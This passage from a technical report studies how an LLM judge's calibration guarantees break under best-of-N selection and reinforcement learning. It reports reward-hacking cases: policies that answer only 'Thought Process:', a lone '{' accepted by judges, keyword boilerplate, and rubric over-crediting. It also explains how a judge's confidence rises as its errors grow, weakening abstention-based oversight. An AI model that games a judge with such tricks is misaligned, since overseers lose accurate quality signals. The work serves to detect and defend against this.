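A radius of 0.01 nats requires calibrating at 93.7%, and 0.1 nats requires 98.3%. A radius of 1 nat requires 99.9998%, which would take more than half a million calibration labels to estimate. With 500 labels, using the largest calibration score as the cutoff guarantees only about 75% at this radius.

This adjustment protects prediction sets, and the exact worst-case formula above gives a similar one for a judge that abstains. If the judge accepts 40% of cases, the developer has to certify its disagreement rate at 4.6% under the old policy to keep it at or below 10% for any shift of up to 0.01 nats. That allows 5 disagreements in 200 accepted cases.

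The method requires no assumption about the direction of the shift, but the radius must be at least as large as the actual shift. Cauchois and colleagues propose ways to estimate a plausible radius from variation within the existing data, which they describe as heuristic. Variation among old answers may be a poor guide to what a newly trained policy will write.

### Distances between scores

TV counts a case whose score moves from 0.20 to 0.21 as much as one whose score moves from 0.20 to 0.90. The Wasserstein distance W also takes into account how far scores move. It is the smallest average movement that turns one distribution of scores into the other. Xu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein-Regularized Conformal Prediction under General Distribution Shift*, bound the change in coverage by

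√(2LW),

where L is the highest density of the calibration scores. If L is 2 and scores move by 0.001 on average, coverage changes by at most 0.063.

The bound requires scores that are spread out. Many language models output round confidence scores such as 0.90 or 0.95, which makes L infinite and the bound useless. The problem is practical, because a tiny shift in the scores could push a whole cluster of cases across the threshold. The scores also depend on the true labels, so measuring W for a new policy requires labeled cases from that policy. Xu and colleagues avoid this requirement by assuming that the new distribution is a mixture of ones they have already seen, which is hard to justify for a policy that has learned to do something new.

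Correia and Louizos derive a version that needs no labels from the new distribution. For each new case, they compute the score of every possible label and take the lowest and highest. The true score must lie between these extremes, which limits how far the distribution of scores can have moved. A confident judge gives very different scores to "people agree" and "people disagree", so the extremes are far apart and the limit is loose. Correia and Louizos also try narrower limits, which usually held in their experiments on images but are not guaranteed to hold. Their main bounds apply to the coverage gap averaged over all values of α, so the gap at the value the developer cares about could be larger.

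In *Coverage Guarantees for Pseudo-Calibrated Conformal Prediction under Distribution Shift*, Siahkali, Verma and Gupta (2026) use a classifier's own predictions as labels for the new data. The coverage they guarantee is the target coverage minus two terms, one for the classifier's loss on the old data and one for the size of the shift. The guarantee assumes that the score changes smoothly with the input and that inputs with a given label move by only a limited distance.

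On images of handwritten digits, ordinary calibration aiming for 80% coverage achieved 72% after a mild distortion and 24% after a severe one. Under the severe distortion, using the classifier's predictions as labels raised coverage to 33%, and replacing the least certain predictions with random labels raised it to 53%. The theory also assumes that each label is equally common before and after the shift. For a judge that approves or rejects answers, the new policy must therefore write good answers exactly as often as the old one, but developers usually train a new policy to change that rate.

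## When the judge picks its favourite of many samples

Best-of-N sampling is the simplest way to optimize against a judge. For each prompt, the policy writes N answers, the judge scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The policy doesn't change, but the answers users see are distributed differently from single samples, so a certificate based on single samples doesn't cover them. Unlike the shifts discussed so far, this one follows a known rule, so we can calculate its size.

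### The winner's curse

Suppose the quality of answers to a prompt is normally distributed with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The judge's score is quality plus independent noise with the same distribution, so scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The judge picks the highest-scoring of 16 answers. The largest of 16 draws from a standard normal distribution is 1.77 on average, so the winner's score averages about 1.41 × 1.77 = 2.5. Quality and noise contribute equally to the variance, so on average half of any score is quality. The winner's quality therefore averages about 1.25, which is much better than a single sample, but half of the apparent gain is noise.

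For an answer chosen in advance, the noise in the judge's score averages zero. The winner's score tends to be too high, because a lucky error makes an answer more likely to win. Statisticians call this the winner's curse, and decision analysts call it the optimizer's curse. Smith and Winkler (2007), in the *Correction to* their 2006 paper "The Optimizer's Curse", report simulations in which the expected disappointment shrinks as the true values of the options move further apart.

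Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, give a general formula. If quality has standard deviation s and the noise has standard deviation e, the winner's score exceeds its quality on average by

(1 − h²) · σ · κ + E[c],

where σ² = s² + e² is the variance of the scores, h² = s²/σ² is the share of it due to quality, and κ is the expected maximum of N standard normal draws (1.03 for N = 4 and 1.77 for N = 16). The last term is the average of any error c that all the candidates share. A judge that is too generous to every answer to a prompt will still pick the same winner, but its generosity can lift the winner over the threshold.

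A threshold also adds its own bias. Hu and Tang consider a single candidate whose true value is one noise standard deviation below the threshold. Its score has zero error on average, but when the score exceeds the threshold, it is too high by an average of 1.53 noise standard deviations.

Hu and Tang tested this on language models that repeatedly rewrote their own instructions and kept a rewrite if it scored better on a small set of questions. With 16 questions, the final instruction's score on those questions exceeded its accuracy on 600 others by 13 to 20 percentage points. With 256 questions, the excess was 1 to 5 points. For rewrites accepted in the first round with 16 questions, the predicted average overstatement was 9.0 points and the observed average was 9.1. The two agree only on average. In one setting, the predicted overstatement was 7.0 points and the observed overstatement was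 12.9.

The noise in those experiments came from having few questions, so more questions reduced it. But a judge's error about a particular answer doesn't shrink when the developer adds prompts. Asking the judge again, or averaging several judges, removes only the part of the error that varies between verdicts.

The judge's own preferences can't reveal the problem either. A fresh sample beats the winner only if it is the best of all N + 1 answers, which happens with probability 1/(N + 1). The judge therefore prefers the winner with probability N/(N + 1), or 98.5% for N = 64, even if its scores are random. *Privacy Without Regret* (2026) contrasts this win rate with a lower bound showing that the loss in true quality can grow in proportion to the judge's typical error times √N, up to logarithmic factors.

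### Noise with heavy tails

With normally distributed noise, the winner's quality keeps rising with N, although the overstatement rises too. This depends on very large errors being as rare as very good answers. If the noise instead follows a distribution whose extreme values are much more common, such as Student's t, an extremely high score is much more likely to come from a huge error than from exceptional quality. The winner's quality then rises at first as N grows, but later falls back towards that of a single sample.

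Suppose quality and noise have the same normal distributions as before, but 1% of answers contain a phrase that adds 10 points to the judge's score, whatever their quality. If a pool contains such an answer, it almost always wins. Across all pools, the winner's average quality falls from about 1.07 for N = 16 to 0.93 for N = 64 and 0.6 for N = 256, even though its average score keeps rising.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) defines the "hacking threshold" as the point where further selection starts to lower true quality. It argues that as selection increases, true quality either keeps moving in one direction or reverses exactly once, which fits the rise and fall found in studies of over-optimization scaling. For best-of-N, this is guaranteed if average quality changes direction at most once as the judge's score rises. In the example with the phrase, average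 quality changes direction twice. At N = 10,000, a pool contains about a hundred answers with the phrase, and the highest-scoring of those wins, with an average quality of about 1.8. A developer who sees quality fall and then rise again could wrongly conclude that the judge has become reliable.

### What happens above the threshold

Now suppose a judge approves 40% of single answers, and 1% of all answers are confident false approvals, which means that the judge approves them above its threshold although people would reject them. People then disagree with 2.5% of its approvals, comfortably within a certificate at α = 0.10. If every prompt has the same 1% rate, a pool of 64 answers contains at least one confident false approval with probability

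1 − 0.99⁶⁴ ≈ 0.47.

How often such an answer wins depends on its rank among the approved answers. The certificate limits the share of errors above the threshold but not how high those errors score. The table gives the disagreement rate among approved winners for three possible rankings.

| N | False approvals score lowest | False approvals score like correct ones | False approvals score highest |
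|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| 4 | 1.0% | 2.5% | 4.5% |
| 16 | 0.01% | 2.5% | 14.9% |
| 64 | almost 0 | 2.5% | 47.4% |

All three judges would get the same certificate from single samples. Best-of-N is the safest way to use the policy with the first judge, but the certificate fails by N = 16 with the third. We expect good judges to resemble the first for ordinary mistakes, because a higher score usually means a better answer. The third column describes errors that raise the score by themselves, like the phrase above.

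The 47% also assumes that the errors are spread evenly over prompts, which is the worst case for a given average rate. If they all occur on a tenth of the prompts, where each answer has a 10% chance of being a false approval, nearly every pool of 64 on those prompts will contain one. The other prompts produce no false approvals, so at most 10% of all winners can be false approvals.

### A shift with a ceiling

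An answer can win only if it appears in the pool, and N draws give it at most N chances to appear. Selection therefore multiplies the probability of any output by at most N. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, derive the exact distribution. If no two answers have the same score, the probability that answer y wins is

F(y)ᴺ − F⁻(y)ᴺ,

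where F(y) is the probability that a single sample scores no higher than y, and F⁻(y) the probability that it scores strictly lower. The difference between F(y) and F⁻(y) is the original probability of y, and raising both to the power N can enlarge that difference by a factor of at most N. For long texts, where each answer is individually improbable, the likelihood ratio is approximately N · uᴺ⁻¹, with u the answer's rank from 0 to 1. At N = 16, the best possible answer becomes 16 times as likely, and a median one becomes about 2,000 times less likely.

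Best-of-N can therefore only select answers that could also have appeared in the calibration data. A flaw that occurs in one answer out of 10,000 can appear in at most 0.64% of selected answers at N = 64. Training has no such limit and can make the same flaw appear in most answers.

Beirami and colleagues also prove that the KL divergence of best-of-N from the original policy is at most

log N − (N − 1)/N,

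which is 0.64 nats for N = 4, 1.8 for N = 16 and 3.2 for N = 64. Earlier papers had treated this formula as the exact divergence. A policy with only two equally likely answers shows why it isn't. However large N is, the divergence can't exceed log 2, or 0.69 nats, whereas the formula grows without limit. For long texts the formula is nearly exact. If no answer has a probability above one in a million, the divergence at N = 64 is within about 0.01 nats of it.

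The KL bound gives a much weaker certificate than the factor of N. For the judge in the table, a divergence of 0.49 nats already allows every approval to be wrong, so the bound is useless at N = 4. The actual worst case there is 4.5%, because selection can favour errors only as much as the pool of samples allows.

### Calibrating on the winners

A developer can use labels on single samples to certify the judge's favourite of N samples only by reweighting the labels by rank. A sample whose judge score has rank u, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, gets weight N · uᴺ⁻¹. This weighting reduces the effective sample size to about (2N − 1)/N² of the number of labels. With 500 labels, the effective sample size is about 61 at N = 16 and 16 at N = 64, before counting any error in the estimated ranks.

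Labelling the winners is better. For each calibration prompt, the policy writes N answers, the judge picks one, and people label only that one. The 500 labelled winners have the same distribution as the winners users will see, so the usual threshold scan works, provided the prompts are independent draws from the same source as the users' prompts. This takes more computation but no more human labour. The scan may reject every threshold, which means selection has made the judge too unreliable to certify at that N.

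The certificate then holds for one policy, one judge and one value of N, including the rule for breaking ties. If the acceptance threshold applies to the same score that picks the winner, raising N to M multiplies the disagreement rate by at most M/N, because no answer becomes more than M/N times as likely to win and the acceptance rate can't fall. A developer who certifies a disagreement rate of 8% at N = 16 can therefore promise a rate of no more than 10% at N = 20. There is no comparable limit when N is reduced, because low-scoring answers that rarely won before become more likely to win.

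The labels must also not be used in the selection. When Hu and Tang scored the starting and final instructions on 64 questions never used to choose between rewrites, the average bias in the reported gain disappeared. Individual estimates were still off by about 6 points, so a developer with few fresh labels gets an unbiased but imprecise estimate.

### Choosing between close candidates

A judge can also fail at best-of-N because it can't tell the candidates apart. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) studied 5,000 Chatbot Arena prompts, each with four answers from Llama models. Two of the four answers came from the same policy. GPT-5 scored each answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared its choices with reference scores released with the data, not with new human ratings.

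The correlation between the judge's scores and the reference scores was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. Most of the variance in both sets of scores lay between prompts (74% for the judge and 81% for the reference), and predicting which prompts get better answers doesn't help the judge pick the best answer to a given prompt. The judge found the best answer 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% for a random choice. Its choices achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that perfect selection would have achieved, a share that Landesberg calls recovery.

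The judge also used only about 20 different scores, and two thirds of the pairs of answers to the same prompt were tied. Suppose four answers have qualities of 0.90, 0.70, 0.69 and 0.68, and the judge gives them all the same score. The choice is then random, so the expected quality is about 0.74 and recovery is zero.

In the simple model of quality plus normal noise, the winner's expected quality is κ times the correlation between score and quality. Perfect selection would achieve κ, so recovery should equal the within-prompt correlation at any N. Landesberg's comparison of five judges on 500 prompts comes close to this prediction.

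| Judge | Overall correlation | Within-prompt correlation | Recovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

A judge whose scores contain equal amounts of quality and noise, as in the first example, would have a correlation of 0.71, and GPT-5.2 almost exactly matches this. The other judges' scores contain more noise than quality.

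Calibrating the scores did not help, because a curve that never falls as the score rises can't reorder the candidates. On average, such curves lowered recovery by only 0.3 percentage points while raising the overall correlation by about 23%. Abstaining on close calls did little better. Landesberg tried using reference labels for the quarter of prompts with the smallest gap between the top two scores. The average quality of the final choices was 0.796, compared with 0.795 when the prompts were picked at random and 0.834 with the best possible picks. A wide gap made an error slightly less likely, but errors on such prompts lost more quality. Prompting the judge for a confidence interval worked better, capturing 26% of the available benefit in a test on 500 prompts.

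Direct comparisons between answers gave mixed results. On 7,000 pairs, they cut ties from 60% to 4% and raised recovery from 21% to 61%, although 500 of those pairs included a deliberately unhelpful answer that was easy to reject. In a test with only 100 prompts, GPT-4.1-mini chose among four answers, and recovery was 12% when it compared every pair and 26% when it scored each answer separately.

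Most of this evidence concerns answers from different policies, whereas best-of-N normally samples from one. In Landesberg's only test with four samples from a single policy, recovery was 2.2%, but the test had just 24 prompts, and another language model supplied the labels.

Research agents, which search for evidence and write long reports, pose a harder version of the problem. *Time to REFLECT* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to insert one specific flaw, such as a fabricated source, into each copy of records of these agents' work, and people checked the edits. A judge passed the basic test if it scored the original strictly higher than one flawed copy. The best accuracy among 14 judges was 45.7% for flaws in reasoning, 54.5% for flaws in tool use and 47.5% for flaws in final reports. These figures aren't directly comparable with the 50% expected from guessing, because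 ties counted as failures.

In the best-of-N test, the original had to outscore all of its 4 to 7 flawed copies. Accuracy fell, most of all for records of the agents' reasoning and tool use. Some decline is unavoidable, since the judge fails if even one flawed copy scores as high as the original or higher. If a judge preferred the original in half of the pairs and the results were independent, the original would beat four copies only 6% of the time, so the decline doesn't show that judges get worse at comparing answers when there are more of them. The test still shows how unreliable a judge's favourite can be when the alternatives differ from it in a single passage.

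Both studies mainly measure whether judges can rank close candidates. A judge that ranks them at random wastes the extra samples, but its winner is on average as good as a single sample. Errors that attract high scores are more dangerous because they can make the winner worse than a single sample, and increasingly worse as N grows. Landesberg's pools of four would rarely expose them, since an error in 1% of answers appears in only about 4% of such pools. A developer can tell which problem a judge has by having people label the winner and a randomly chosen answer from each pool, at the value of N used in deployment. If the winners are only as good as the random answers, the judge can't rank the candidates, and if they are worse, selection is favouring the judge's errors.

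## What reinforcement learning against a judge does to the outputs

Unlike best-of-N sampling, reinforcement learning changes the policy. For each prompt, the policy generates a group of answers, the judge scores them, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. The adjusted policy then generates the next group. After a few hundred rounds, it may mostly generate answers that the original policy almost never produced, and a calibration set from the original policy may contain none of them.

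### How small gains compound

GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a common training algorithm, samples a group of answers to each prompt. It computes each answer's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the answer's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. The advantage determines how strongly training reinforces the answer. If the judge approves one of eight answers, that answer has an advantage of about 2.5. If it approves six of the eight, each of the six has an advantage of only about 0.5. A false approval therefore has the most influence on hard prompts, where the judge approves few other answers.

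Training against a judge is much more powerful than selecting once because it repeats the selection. Suppose the judge picks the best of four answers to each prompt, the policy learns to imitate the winners perfectly, and the cycle starts again. Each cycle can make an answer up to four times as likely. After seven cycles, each of the policy's answers is effectively the best of 4⁷ = 16,384 original answers, although each cycle samples only four per prompt.

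The same compounding can make a rare trick common. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) sampled 174,760 answers to mathematics problems from a small model. Only 19 consisted of an empty trick, such as a lone bracket or a bare claim to be correct. A calibration set of 500 answers would probably contain none. But if training raised the odds of these answers by 5% at every step, they would make up half of all answers after about 190 steps.

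Training can only reinforce a trick that the policy happens to write, so this growth may never begin. Once it does, the trick can spread quickly. The policy uses the same parameters for all prompts, so rewarding a trick on one prompt makes the policy more likely to produce it on others.

*No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, therefore also requires that a search cannot find any region of inputs where the score is wrong if the judge is used as a reward. Otherwise, according to the survey, the judge's original calibration "stops holding".

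### The over-optimization curve

Reward hacking means raising the judge's score without raising the quality that the score is meant to measure. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured how it develops as a policy moves away from its starting point. The study used reward models, language models fine-tuned to predict which of two answers people will prefer. Human labels would have been too expensive, so Gao and colleagues used a "gold" reward model in place of people. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimized policies against the proxies, and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

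The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose and then fell. With d as the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, they fitted the change in gold score under reinforcement learning with

R(d) = d · (α − β log d).

The constants α and β depend on the proxy's size and training data (this α is not the tolerated disagreement rate). The formula peaks where its slope is zero, at log d = α/β − 1. It returns to zero at log d = α/β, so the policy is back to its original quality when d is e times its value at the peak, or equivalently when the KL divergence is about 7.4 times its value at the peak.

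The peak is broad, so stopping a little late loses little of the gain on average. At twice the KL divergence of the peak, the policy still has 92% of its maximum gain, and at four times, 61%. But finding the peak requires the gold score, because the proxy score does not show where quality starts to fall.

Later work has confirmed the rise and fall but not this exact curve. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found the same pattern in methods that train directly on pairs of answers, without a separate reward model. It used GPT-4's preferences as the reference. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the logarithm may not be essential. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that Gao and colleagues never found a clear law for the number of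 preference labels.

The effect of the policy's size is also uncertain. As Wang recounts, Gao and colleagues found that a 6-billion-parameter policy over-optimized about as much as a 1.2-billion-parameter one, but they noted that other internal findings contradicted this.

The evidence that an agreement guarantee fails under training is indirect. The curves above describe average quality, not how often people disagree with a judge's confident verdicts. The reward models of 2022 scored every answer and never abstained, and none of the more recent experiments below reports a disagreement rate for a calibrated judge that abstains. Wang's experiment with preset thresholds comes closest, but it measured how many wrong answers the judge accepted, not what share of accepted answers were wrong.

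### From answers to empty openers

In the most extreme case, the policy stops answering. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on 30,000 questions in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*. A much larger model, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, compared each response with a reference answer and rewarded those it judged correct. During training, responses shrank to fewer than 30 tokens and KL divergence from the starting policy rose sharply, despite a small penalty for moving away from it.

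Zhao and colleagues then gave the trained policy 5,000 other questions. In 94% of cases its entire response was "Thought Process:", and most of the rest were variations on "Let's solve this problem step by step." The judge marked about 90% of these responses as correct. No human graded them, but a human grader would almost certainly have marked them wrong.

The same judge had done well on ordinary answers. In a separate test, five of the researchers graded each of 500 responses, and the judge's agreement with their majority vote had a Cohen's kappa of 0.88 (kappa corrects for chance agreement, and 1 is perfect agreement). Yet across five benchmarks, the judge accepted "Thought process:" as a correct answer to 67% to 91% of the questions. A developer who calibrated it on ordinary answers would have had no reason to suspect this.

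Some newer judges have similar flaws. Lyu and colleagues found that Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, released in 2026, accepted a lone "{" as the answer to 85% of mathematics problems. But Qwen3.8-27B accepted each of their 14 tricks on at most 1.5% of problems.

Exploits can also look like ordinary work. Wahi describes an optimizer that repeatedly rewrote a contract-review agent's instructions. The loop kept whatever scored well, as reinforcement learning does, but it was not reinforcement learning because the agent's parameters stayed fixed. A judge checked whether the agent's explanations matched those of human reviewers, and it weighted certain keywords heavily. The optimizer made the agent open every explanation with boilerplate containing those keywords.

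The share of explanations that passed rose from 23.1% to 80.0%, but the agent was no more precise at finding defects. Human reviewers supplied Wahi's reference labels for this kind of work. The samples must have been small, and no suite in the paper is the right size to produce both percentages, so the number of scored explanations probably changed between the two measurements.

Wang also describes a 2026 experiment by Zhou that trained Qwen3 policies on school mathematics through self-play, using a judge without reference answers. The judge's pass rate rose while accuracy stayed flat, and judges from other model families also accepted the wrong answers.

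### Satisfying a checklist

For open-ended questions, developers often give the judge a rubric of criteria for each prompt and reward the model for the weighted share that the judge marks as met. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct this way on medical and science questions. The training judge was either the cheap, weak GPT-4o-mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 graded the same answers with the same rubrics but did not influence training.

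Every 25 steps, Mahmoud and colleagues took the criteria that the training judge had just begun to mark as met and calculated the share that all three panel members rejected. They also asked the panel to compare the final policy with the original on a scale from 1 to 7, without using a rubric.

| Domain and training judge | Agreement with the panel before training | Share of newly credited criteria the panel rejects | Change in overall quality without a rubric |
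|---|---|---|---|
| Medical, GPT-4o-mini | 82.9% | 39%, rising to 65% | −2.26 |
| Medical, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 15–21%, no trend | −0.95 |
| Science, GPT-4o-mini | 75.8% | 63%, rising to 75% | −1.65 |
| Science, GPT-OSS-120B | 92.1% | 19–28%, no trend | −0.31 |

With the weak judge, the training reward rose sharply while the panel's reward levelled off. Policies of 14 and 32 billion parameters did better by the panel's standards, but the share of newly credited criteria that the panel rejected rose by about 25 percentage points for them too. This share covers only newly credited criteria, so it is not the disagreement rate over everything the judge credits. A criterion can also count as newly credited because the judge was inconsistent, which would make the share high even without exploitation.

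In both domains and throughout training, the judges made three kinds of mistake in nearly constant proportions. They gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion, when it merely implied the required content, or when it was on the right topic but missed the specific point. The strong judge made them about a seventh as often. Unlike the empty openers, these mistakes were not new, so a calibration set could have contained examples of all three and still greatly understated how often they would occur after training.

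The last column of the table suggests a problem with the rubrics themselves. In the medical run with the strong judge, the panel preferred the trained policy on 85.8% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the original policy on 78.4% when it did not. Without the rubric, it rated the trained policy 1.07 points higher for completeness but 2.91 lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness. About 90% of the rubric weight went to criteria that reward including something. Adding material is an easy way to satisfy such criteria, and the answers became 2.8 times as long.

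However, these judges were not neutral about length, because they were instructed to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. That standard is sensible, but other readers might give more weight to completeness.

All of these results use models as the reference. Mahmoud and colleagues did compare the panel with medical and science experts, but on older answers from GPT-4 models. Panel members scored between 79.4 and 81.3 on macro-F1, a measure of accuracy that counts passes and fails equally. The strong training judge scored about 80, so it agreed with the experts about as well as the panel members did. Its close agreement with the panel during training may partly reflect shared errors. Each configuration also had only one training run.

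A developer can decide when to stop training by using a signal that needs neither a panel nor human labels. Mahmoud and colleagues showed the policy the rubric, let it write answers, and measured how much less probable those answers were when it could not see the rubric. This gap closes as the policy learns to do what the rubric asks without seeing it. The signal followed the panel's reward closely in all four main runs (with correlations of 0.91 to 0.97), and the gap stopped closing at about the time the panel's reward peaked under the weak judge. A developer going by the training reward would have stopped at or near the end of the run. As with the broad peak in the older formula, the loss from doing so was modest, at most 1.8% of the panel's reward across three policy sizes. The signal shows when the policy has stopped learning from the rubric, but it doesn't measure the rubric's quality.

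### Predicting which flaw training will find

A judge can have many flaws that a policy never exploits. Lyu and colleagues propose to predict the first one from its exposure, the expected number of rewarded uses per training step:

exposure = answers per step × share of answers using the trick × share of those the judge accepts.

Suppose a judge accepts one trick 61% of the time and another 90% of the time, but the policy uses the first trick four times as often as the second. In total, the first trick is accepted about 2.7 times as often, so the policy should learn to exploit it first.

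To test this, Lyu and colleagues trained a policy of 1.5 billion parameters on mathematics problems with seven judges. The reference was a rule-based checker that compared each final answer with the known solution, and it matched a manual audit on 195 of 200 responses. The policy almost never produced the tricks on its own, so they first fine-tuned it on examples of them. The policy then exploited a trick in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first trick it exploited had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest acceptance rate in only 6.

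Accuracy on ordinary answers was a poor predictor of whether the policy would exploit a judge. A fine-tuned judge was more accurate on the policy's answers than the original it was trained from (97.9% compared with 93.3%), but on hard problems the policy exploited the fine-tuned judge in all three runs and the original in one. The fine-tuned judge accepted a lone "{" on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the original.

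In the main runs, exploitation began only after the judge had rewarded a trick between 234 and 804 times. The original policy wrote tricks so rarely that even a judge that accepted all of them would have rewarded fewer than 0.03 per step. If that rate did not grow during training, reaching 234 would take about 8,000 steps. The runs lasted 300 steps, so the absence of exploitation in the three control runs without planted tricks is not surprising.

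Patching one flaw may not help for long. In two runs, Lyu and colleagues blocked the trick the policy had previously exploited, and it began to exploit another only 10 or 20 steps later than before. The method also covers only tricks that someone has thought to test. Planted examples made up about a quarter of the fine-tuning data in the main runs, but in six further runs with only two planted tricks, which together made up 3% to 3.8% of the data, exposure again identified the first trick exploited in all six.

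Other researchers have studied the same question with different references. Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues (2026), in *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked*, built tasks whose true reward could be computed exactly and degraded the verifier in seven ways, including using a language model as the judge. They predicted the type of hacking from an audit of the verifier and a short pilot run that recorded how often the verifier gave the maximum reward. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted known biases in rubric judges, then measured how soon a policy found each bias and how quickly the exploitation spread. They used language models as judges and detectors, with a blinded audit by the researchers and human validation as checks.

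A calibration set is not enough to estimate how exposed a judge is to exploitation. The developer also has to test the judge separately on suspected tricks and draw far more samples from the policy than people could label by hand.

### When quality rises with the reward

Training against an imperfect judge often improves the policy. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained against the strong judge, the panel's reward rose along with the training reward. They also tested the medical policies on HealthBench, a set of health conversations with physician-written rubrics, with GPT-4.1 as the grader. Training against the strong judge raised the score from roughly 0.23 to 0.316. With the weak judge, the score peaked at 0.293 and fell to 0.277, still well above where it started. The same trained policies lost to the original policy when judges worked without a rubric, so the improvement depends on what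 counts as quality.

Whether training improves correctness seems to depend heavily on the share of errors among the rewarded answers at the start. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) simulated training with a verifier that rewards some wrong answers. When these "hacked" answers started at a share of 0.1, correctness and reward both rose. At 0.3, correctness rose and then fell, and at 0.5, it fell throughout. A judge certified at α = 0.10 on its approvals would start near the safest of these levels, but limits found in a simulation with a few simple parameters may not carry over to language models.

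Easy prompts also help prevent exploitation. In Lyu and colleagues' experiments, the policy never exploited a trick on problems it could already solve most of the time. The vulnerable judges approved 61% to 67% of its early answers on these problems, compared with 19% to 23% on hard ones, so each accepted trick had a much smaller advantage.

An ideal update with a yes-or-no reward shows why errors sometimes stay under control. It multiplies the probability of every approved answer to a given prompt by the same factor, whether the answer is right or wrong, so the share of errors among those answers does not change. Errors take over when they are easier to learn than correct answers. For example, the wrongly approved answer "Thought process:" is the same for every problem, whereas each problem needs its own correct solution.

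But even this ideal update can break an agreement guarantee. Suppose half the prompts are easy, and the policy's answers to them are right 70% of the time and wrong but approved 1% of the time. On the hard half, its answers are right 4% of the time and wrong but approved 1% of the time. The judge approves every right answer, so at the start people disagree with 2 of every 76 approvals, or 2.6%. Training then continues until the judge approves everything. The share of approvals that are wrong is still 1 in 71 on easy prompts and 1 in 5 on hard ones, but hard prompts now supply half of all approvals. The policy gives a right answer 89% of the time instead of 37%, yet people disagree with 10.7% of the judge's approvals, more than a certificate at α = 0.10 allows.

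## Why the judge stays confident on outputs optimized against it

Optimizing a policy against a judge can raise the judge's error rate while its confidence holds steady or even rises. This weakens the safeguard of having the judge abstain and send cases to people when its confidence is low. If confidence fell as errors increased, people would review more cases and could notice the problem. If it holds steady or rises, they review no more cases than before, and possibly fewer, even as the verdicts get worse.

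### Confidence and familiarity

A judge's confidence measures how strongly it favours one verdict over the other. Suppose it computes the log-odds of approval, m, and reports a confidence of 1 / (1 + e^(−|m|)). This confidence depends only on m, so if m is 3, it is 0.95 whether the answer resembles thousands of calibration examples or none.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018), in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*, showed that ReLU networks almost always have high confidence when they classify inputs far from their training data. The units in these networks pass on positive inputs and turn negative ones into zero. If we keep multiplying an input by larger numbers, the network eventually acts as a single affine function (a linear function plus a constant). The gap between two classes' scores then usually grows in proportion to the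 multiplier, and confidence approaches 1. *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) builds on this explanation and adds an extra class that dominates far from the data.

This result doesn't apply directly to language models, because they take discrete tokens as input and rescale their internal activations. But the way they compute a verdict doesn't guarantee low confidence on unfamiliar text either.

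Training adds a second problem, because the reward often depends on the same m. If the reward is the judge's score or its probability of approval, any change that increases an approved answer's reward also raises the judge's confidence in it. A yes-or-no reward with a cutoff at 0.5 is different, because an answer gets the same reward at 0.51 confidence as at 0.99. A careful developer might instead reward only approvals above the certified threshold and give nothing when the judge abstains. Training then favours answers on which the judge doesn't abstain, so the abstention rate falls.

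### A judge with one valid and one spurious feature

A small model shows all of this happening at once. Suppose each answer has two features: V measures how sound the reasoning is, and U measures how authoritative the answer sounds. People consider half of the answers good and half bad. In the calibration data, both features are normally distributed with a variance of 2 and an average of +1 in good answers and −1 in bad ones, and they are independent within each group. The correct log-odds that an answer is good are then simply

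m = V + U.

A judge that uses this formula is perfectly calibrated. U belongs in the formula because authoritative answers in the calibration data are better on average. The judge gives a verdict when its confidence is at least 0.90, or equivalently when m is above 2.2 or below −2.2.

Now training adds a constant t to U in every answer. The soundness of the reasoning doesn't change, so people's labels don't change either. The judge's log-odds rise by t, but the correct log-odds are still m − t. At t = 4, an answer with m = 4 gets a confidence of 0.98, although it is as likely to be bad as good.

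| Push t | Average confidence | Abstention rate | Disagreement with verdicts given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.84 | 52% | 3.7% |
| 2 | 0.86 | 46% | 12.6% |
| 4 | 0.91 | 27% | 31.8% |
| 6 | 0.97 | 9% | 45.0% |

At t = 2, the disagreement rate already exceeds 10%, while average confidence has barely moved. As t grows further, the judge approves everything and people disagree with half its verdicts.

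The abstention rate can rise before it falls. On harder prompts, where 80% of the answers are bad, the same judge confidently rejects many answers before training. These answers pass through the uncertain range before the judge approves them, so the abstention rate rises from 52% to 62% at t = 2 and then falls to 15% at t = 6. A rise in abstentions during training is therefore worth investigating, and a later fall doesn't mean the problem has gone away.

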